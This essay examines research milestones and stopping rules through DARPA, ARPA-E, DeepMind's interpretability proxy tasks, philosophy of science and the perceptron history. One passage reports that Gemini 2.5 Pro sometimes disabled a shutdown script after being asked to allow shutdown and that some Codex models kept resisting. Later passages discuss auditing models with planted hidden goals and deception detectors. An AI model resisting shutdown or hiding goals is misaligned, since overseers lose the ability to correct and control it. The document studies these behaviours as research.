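The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, asks about milestones before it funds a project. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote the eight questions listed in DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*. Applicants have to state their aim without jargon and explain how people do the job today, what is new in their approach, and who would care if it worked. They also give the risks, the cost and the time needed. The last question is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" The questions are still in use, and ARPA-H (2024), the equivalent agency for health, has added others, including how everyone will get access to the results.

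An applicant who answers all eight of DARPA's questions has named a goal, a date and a test, which is more than many old AI forecasts contained. But DARPA doesn't ask how likely the team would be to pass its exams if the approach were wrong, so a team could answer every question well and still propose exams that it can hardly fail.

DARPA's reliance on milestones has varied. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes the 1960s and 1990s as periods when the agency focused on choosing the right people and gave them broad instructions. Under Heilmeier, and again under Tony Tether from 2001 to 2008, it emphasised "go/no-go" reviews, and Tether's DARPA ended projects that missed a milestone. ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, dates from the 1960s, but its success isn't strong evidence against milestones, because DARPA was working on different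 problems in each period and one enormous success can outweigh hundreds of failures.

### What ARPA-E's records show

ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's version of DARPA, gave the researchers Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney access to its internal records. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) includes their early results. The average project received $2.3 million. Each team agreed on technical milestones with a programme director, who rated its progress green, yellow or red every quarter. Green meant the team was on track, yellow meant it had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed major ones and might not recover.

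ARPA-E directors gave green ratings in 55 percent of quarters, yellow in 38 percent and red in 7 percent. Of the projects rated red, 34 percent had a better rating the next quarter. About 39 percent of projects were rated red at least once, but ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early (about 6 percent).

All but three of those 25 had a final rating of red. This suggests that missed milestones influenced the decision, but the evidence is partly circular because the directors who gave the ratings also recommended which projects to end. One advantage of the ratings is that teams don't grade themselves. In its slides for new projects, the agency warns that its view is "not always a carbon copy of your self-assessment" (ARPA-E, 2024).

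Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that staff often revised projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects with a shortened timeline or reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications, than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts.

One explanation is that staff correctly identified the weak projects. Another is that a team with a three-year plan has little to publish if its funding stops after 18 months, whereas a team that always had 18 months plans to finish by then. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the data, because nobody knows what the shortened projects would have achieved if they had continued. The National Academies note that drawing firm conclusions about the effect of changing milestones would require a control group, which is extremely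 difficult to create in a government programme. A funder could create a small one by continuing to fund a few projects picked at random from those it meant to stop.

There is better evidence that funders need information gathered after a project starts. ARPA-E's directors often funded proposals that outside reviewers had scored poorly. In a separate paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that choosing projects this way caused no significant loss in short-term performance. So among funded projects, at least, the reviewers' scores were a poor guide to which would do well.

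Projects may also end for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), another US government funder, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of those projects ended early. ATP attributes 56 percent of the early endings to business reasons, such as a change of ownership or strategy, and only 14 percent to a lack of technical progress. Counting all 77 as technical failures would greatly overestimate how many of the problems were too hard.

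### DeepMind's two-week limit

Research teams can use milestones over much shorter periods. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, proposed a method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*:

1. Choose a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a "North Star", that would help to make advanced AI safe.
2. Find a proxy task on present models that tracks progress towards that goal.
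3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these fail.
4. If the project begins with open-ended exploration, stop after about two weeks and look for a proxy task that would confirm the findings. Extend the time at most once.

One project's stepping-stone goal was to learn whether a model that seems misaligned really is. The proxy task was to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems when it received notice that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

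The researchers read Gemini's reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they stopped without using more demanding tools. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The explanation fitted Gemini but may not apply to other models, which is a risk with any proxy task.

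The DeepMind team considers a proxy good if success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the real goal. For a milestone to be informative, failing to reach it should also make you doubt that you had made progress.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) defends the time limit by arguing that most research directions are not fruitful, so a team needs to drop bad ones quickly. Suppose 20 percent of directions are good, and that within two weeks 30 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones look promising. A direction that looks promising then has a 60 percent chance of being good. One that doesn't still has a 16 percent chance, down only slightly from 20 percent. The limit is therefore a reasonable way to search many directions, but a team that drops one after two weeks has learned very little about whether it is tractable.

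### Does this starve basic research?

Critics worry that proxy tasks reward whatever researchers can measure and discourage work on basic understanding. In a comment on DeepMind's proposal, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

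Some evidence from biology supports the critics. Azoulay and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds "people, not projects" and lets scientists change direction. The institute's scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. Azoulay and colleagues also think DARPA's approach suits only goals with measurable steps. They doubt it would suit a programme to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure that understanding.

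DeepMind's own post contains a counterexample to the two-week limit. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised a project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. They then developed objective tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. The post says that starting with proxy tasks might not have worked. It attributes the success partly to the team's good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

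The DeepMind team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work and says that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. They expect too many researchers to choose such work because they enjoy it, so they want the next researcher to be more pragmatic. They describe the time limit as a check-in. A team with signs of progress or new ideas can continue, and a team that fails can try another approach to the same problem. They would allow more time for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network.

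This reply is persuasive as advice on how one team should spend its time, but less so for a whole field, because if every team followed it, nobody would do the undirected work.

Basic research can also have milestones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao proposes replacing a network's activations with values predicted from an explanation, as Goodfire later did with its neuron descriptions. Another milestone would be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. Those measures therefore can't show which techniques are better, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao adds that researchers have little reason to adopt a stricter test if it makes their results look no more impressive than earlier ones.

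### How milestones fail

A team whose funding depends on a milestone has a reason to propose an easy one. The 1954 translation demonstration was almost certain to succeed because its developers had chosen the sentences to be translated. Anthropic's 2024 autoencoder paper achieved only the easy items on Stephen Casper's list. ARPA-E's directors counter this by making later milestones harder when a team meets the early ones easily.

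They also soften, postpone or remove milestones that a team has missed. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher, because the database often didn't record a new target or due date. Changing a milestone can be good management, since a team may have learned that the original target was pointless. But it can make the milestone almost useless as evidence. Suppose that every team that misses the moderate milestone gets an easier target, which 90 percent of them reach whether or not their agenda is tractable. Then 98 percent of tractable agendas and 93 percent of intractable ones meet either the original target or the easier one. A funder who sees only the final result should raise their estimate of the probability that the agenda is tractable from 40 to 41 percent, the same as for the nearly certain milestone. Keeping the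 original result on record would preserve the evidence without forcing anyone to stop.

Choosing the test after seeing the results has a similar effect. The DeepMind team allows this for exploratory projects. If a worthless finding has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test, it has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A prediction about an experiment nobody has run yet is much better evidence.

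Researchers can also improve their score on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The DeepMind post describes a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Tuning a method to the test makes an intractable agenda more likely to pass. If its chance of passing in the worked example rises from 30 to 70 percent, meeting the moderate milestone raises the funder's estimate of the chance that the agenda is tractable to only 43 percent.

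### A usable milestone for an alignment agenda

Suppose a team wants to detect goals that an AI system hides from its developers. Researchers have already tested auditors on models in which colleagues had planted hidden goals. According to the DeepMind post, the auditors in one such test had a dataset that included suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A hypothetical milestone that avoids this problem might read as follows.

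| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Auditors identify the hidden goal in at least 14 of 20 models, without seeing the training data |
| Comparison | Auditors who can only talk to the models, with the same AI assistance, identify at most eight |
| Date and resources | December 2027, with four researchers and an agreed computing budget |
| Judge | An outside group that trains the models and keeps the goals secret |
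| Chance of success | 70 percent if the agenda is tractable, 15 percent if it isn't |
| Consequences | The funder doubles the team after a pass, and pays for six months to publish and wind down after a miss |

The comparison is necessary because better AI models could make the task easy without any help from the team's method. Stating the resources prevents arguments about missing money like those that followed the 1976 fusion plan. An outside judge makes it harder to reinterpret a missed milestone. The US Energy Department's office for clean energy demonstrations adopted independent assessments at key points to reduce organisational bias, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

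With these percentages, a pass would raise a 40 percent estimate to 76 percent and a miss would lower it to 19 percent. The 15 percent chance of a misleading pass is the hardest number to justify. A method might find goals that researchers planted but miss goals that developed during ordinary training, and nobody knows how similar the two would look inside a model. If that possibility raises the chance of a misleading pass to 40 percent, a pass should raise the funder's estimate only to 54 percent.

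## When to abandon an agenda: arguments and the perceptron case

A missed milestone gives a funder a reason to think an agenda is less tractable, but whether anyone should leave it also depends on what else they could work on and how many others would continue without them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about when to give up a struggling approach. Neural networks are a good test of their answers, because most researchers left the subject in the 1960s and many returned two decades later.

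### Is there a rule for giving up?

Karl Popper thought honest scientists should state in advance which results would make them abandon a theory. Imre Lakatos argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that good scientists often don't work this way. Every theory faces facts it can't explain, and researchers protect its central claims by adjusting less important assumptions.

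Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something its rivals don't, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its later versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. Lakatos considered Marxism degenerating because, in his view, its followers explained each failed prediction after the event. A funder can apply the same test to a research agenda by asking whether the team's ideas lead it to unexpected results or mainly help it explain why the expected ones haven't come.

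Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standard therefore has no practical force without a time limit, since an apparent decline may be the beginning of a much longer advance. But he argued that a time limit is hard to defend: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

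Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He said scientists could stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this made Lakatos's position almost the same as his own view that no fixed set of rules fits all good science. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article revised in June 2026 still describes the dilemma as an open problem.

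### Working on a theory you don't believe

The problem is easier if we separate believing a theory from working on it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, but may reasonably pursue another that is making faster progress. So a young agenda with few results can deserve more researchers than an established one.

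Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that scientists can have good reasons to work on a theory other than evidence for it, such as its being easy to test or suggesting new experiments. In 2012 Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber applied the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it to continental drift, and argued that geologists of the early twentieth century were wrong to dismiss it as not worth pursuing.

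Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that a scientist who wants true beliefs has good reason to pursue a theory that is probably false only when others are already working on the better one. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks their persistence benefited geology even if it was unreasonable.

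He supported this with a model of chemists who can choose between two methods of finding a molecule's structure. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 60 percent for the better method and 20 percent for the other. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that only one of the methods can succeed.

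| How the chemists choose | Better method | Other method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 60 percent |
| Each tries to win a prize | 85 | 15 | 70 percent |
| Best division for the field | 61 | 39 | 74 percent |

The prize helps because the other method is less crowded. When all 100 chemists use the better method, each has a 0.6 percent chance of winning, but the first to switch has almost a 1 percent chance. Others follow until switching no longer improves a chemist's chance of winning. Ambition leads fewer than half the ideal number of chemists to switch, but the field still gets about two thirds of the possible improvement in its chance of success.

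This works less well if a method needs a minimum number of people before it makes progress. One person who switches then achieves almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group at once. His model also assumes that scientists know each method's chances and what everyone else is doing, an assumption that Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised in 2011. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Viola argues that a good division depends on institutions as well as individual incentives, which gives funders a reason to support unpopular approaches.

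### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. The version he built had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. The machine adjusted the connections to the output units when it made mistakes, but the earlier connections were fixed. Rosenblatt's best result was a proof that if any setting of the adjustable connections would sort the examples correctly, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

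The US Navy, which paid for the work, announced the perceptron in July 1958. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the *New York Times* report that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the much more modest demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right, and was correct 97 times out of 100. It could not have distinguished squares from triangles of similar size in random positions, because it compared images by how much they overlapped.

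Another limit is that an output unit can't detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each input is either on (1) or off (0), and the unit fires when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Each weight must exceed the threshold, so that one input is enough to make the unit fire. The threshold can't be negative, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

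Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves this problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on and cancels their effect on the output. Researchers knew this by 1961, but had no reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single adjustable layer has severe limits. Telling whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even requires at least one intermediate unit that takes input from every point. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires some units to take input from more and more points as the image grows, reaching many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100. Units this large defeat the purpose of the machine, which was to combine many small, simple observations.

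The proofs did not cover training networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert had only an intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", and they called testing this judgement an important research problem. Many people still came to treat the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran later attributed this reading to the success of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules, whose supporters had gained authority and control of resources.

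### Who left and who stayed

Two of the main groups had stopped working on neural networks several years before the book came out. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several adjustable layers. Around 1965 Widrow turned to antennas that learn to suppress interference, using the learning rule his group had developed for neural networks. Other engineers used the rule in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.

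The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had the same technical problem and was running out of money. Charles Rosen, one of its leaders, recalled that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group spent three or four months discussing what to do next, then up to two years persuading the US Defense Department's research agency to fund what became Shakey, the robot in Darrach's *Life* article. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language that symbolic AI researchers used.

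Minsky had argued publicly against perceptrons since the late 1950s and had consulted for SRI, so he may have influenced SRI's decision before he and Papert published *Perceptrons*. The two wanted to change where research funding went. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert mocks the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, but he also admits that "some hostility" lay behind the book and that he thought neural network research was wasting money.

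Rosenblatt knew the perceptron's limits well. In 1962 he published a list of 15 unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers. He kept working on perceptrons during the 1960s and died in a boating accident in 1971. A few others, such as Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, continued to study neural networks through the 1970s.

The training procedure people had been looking for is now called backpropagation. It requires units whose output changes smoothly instead of switching on at a threshold, so that a small change to any connection slightly changes the result. The procedure then uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986.

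### Were they wrong to leave?

Widrow and the SRI group had good reasons to leave. They had identified the main obstacle, tried for years to overcome it and found other projects that suited their skills. The later success of neural networks doesn't show that they would have solved the problem by staying another year or two.

The field is harder to defend for leaving so few people on the problem. How to train a network with several layers was a well-defined mathematical question that a handful of researchers could have studied with little funding. Engineers had been using closely related calculations to plan flight paths since the early 1960s, so someone who knew both that work and neural networks might have found the answer sooner.

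However, the right procedure alone would not have produced modern AI. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that neural networks could not have succeeded 20 years earlier because the silicon they needed would have been unaffordable. The history after 1986 supports this. Neural networks were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but they became the dominant method for image recognition only after 2012, when researchers had much faster chips and much more data. Better funding in the 1970s might have brought the first practical uses forward by some years, at a small cost.

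People retell this story because neural networks came back. Kitcher's other example is the chemist Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston long after nearly everyone else had abandoned it. Kitcher thinks it was useful to give the theory every chance, but the theory never recovered. Anyone who cites perceptrons as a reason for patience should also count cases like this.

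### Why people stay too long

Researchers are often slow to leave failing work. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive with research money to invest. Some chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that an earlier executive had chosen. They then saw how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million, more than any other group gave the division funded first. Staw called this escalating commitment and explained it as an attempt to justify the first decision.

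Sunk costs, meaning unrecoverable money or time, have a similar effect. In a 1985 study, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should fund a new aeroplane that was plainly worse than a competitor's. When the company had already spent 90 percent of the research budget, 85 percent of people voted to spend the rest. Only 17 percent approved the same final sum when the description mentioned no earlier spending.

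Some attempts to repeat Staw's result failed, but a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that personal responsibility and sunk costs both make people more likely to persist. Most of these experiments used imaginary money. Researchers also have reputations to protect, and a laboratory head who would lose that position if an agenda ended may prefer even a tiny chance of success to stopping.

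Past work can still be a good reason to stay with an agenda if it means future work will take less time or money. A team that has spent ten years building a laser should count the working laser as a reason to continue, but not the time spent building it.

People can also abandon an agenda too early. In 1995 Chip Heath found that people who set a budget for a project often stop when they reach it, even when spending a little more would clearly be worthwhile. Researchers may leave just before better tools arrive. In 2023, for example, some interpretability researchers turned from single neurons to autoencoders, a few years before AI agents could investigate neurons one at a time.

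### Comparing two agendas

Researchers can decide whether to switch agendas without first proving that their current one has failed. In the earlier calculation, a goal that researchers had pursued for 100 researcher-years had about a 24 percent chance of success within 900 more. Suppose a new agenda has a 5 percent chance of achieving an equally valuable goal within 100 researcher-years.

The old agenda's chance of success averages about 0.027 percentage points per researcher-year (24 ÷ 900), and the new one's averages 0.05. If each chance is spread evenly over the work, the next researcher should move to the new agenda, even though nothing has refuted the old one.

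But the chance may not be spread evenly across researcher-years. In the model that produced the 24 percent, each tenfold range of difficulty is equally likely, so the next researcher-years are worth more than later ones.

| Further work on the old agenda | Chance of success in that period, if none before |
|---|---|
| First 100 researcher-years | 7.1 percent |
| Second 100 | 4.5 percent |
| Third 100 | 3.3 percent |
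| Ninth 100 | 1.4 percent |

On these figures, the next 100 researcher-years should go to the old agenda, and people should leave it if it still hasn't succeeded by then. The simple average would be the right guide if success were impossible until the end, for instance because the team had to build an expensive machine first.

The answer also depends on who made the 5 percent estimate. If it came from the new agenda's founders and the true figure is 2 percent, the old agenda is better even on the simple average. There has been less time for a new agenda's problems to show, so estimates for it probably need a larger correction.

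### Individuals, teams and fields

An individual can leave because another project suits them better, without claiming that the old one is hopeless. They should allow for the time retraining takes. Under the simple average, someone with ten working years left who needs two to retrain would still gain by moving, since eight years at 0.05 is worth more than ten at 0.027.

A team's choice also depends on whether a smaller group could still make progress. Two people may achieve nothing on an experiment that needs six, but one or two can keep working on a mathematical problem. So the SRI group could have built its robot and still left someone working on how to train networks with several layers.

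A field should rarely abandon an approach completely. If 100 researchers make the same sensible comparison, all of them may leave, even though the field would do better if a few stayed. A funder can prevent this by paying for a few positions on the unpopular approach. The people who take these positions shouldn't have to pretend the approach is likely to succeed.

This also partly answers Feyerabend. He was right that no date proves an approach dead, but a funder doesn't need such proof to decide that the next researcher would be more useful elsewhere. A mistaken decision is also easier to reverse if a few people stay on the approach and the field knows what would justify returning to it.

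### What a stopping rule should contain

Some evidence suggests that stopping rules work. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into a failing project if they had set a minimum target beforehand, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Heath's result suggests the rule should not depend on a budget alone. It should set a target for results and compare the agenda with a named alternative.

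Researchers who set a condition for returning to an agenda should specify the obstacle that made people leave and the evidence that would show it was gone. The SRI group could have written the following in 1965, using only what researchers already knew.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Train a network with two adjustable layers to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs are on |
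| Limit | The end of 1967, or six researcher-years if that comes first |
| Alternative | The robot project, with its own estimated cost and chance of success |
| After a miss | One person keeps working on training and the rest move |
| Record | The group publishes every training method that failed |
| Condition for returning | Someone meets the target, or computing becomes 100 times cheaper |
| Review | A named person checks both conditions every two years |

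The rule should state clearly that a missed estimate means scaling back the work but doesn't show that the goal is unattainable. Many people overlooked this distinction after the ALPAC report.

The review matters because people who leave a subject stop reading about it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams met this target in 1986 with a network that learned to tell odd from even, and their work was hard to miss. Werbos's 1974 thesis attracted little attention, so a reviewer might easily have overlooked it. The fall in the price of computing would have been much easier to notice and given the group a reason to try again, even if nobody had read the thesis.
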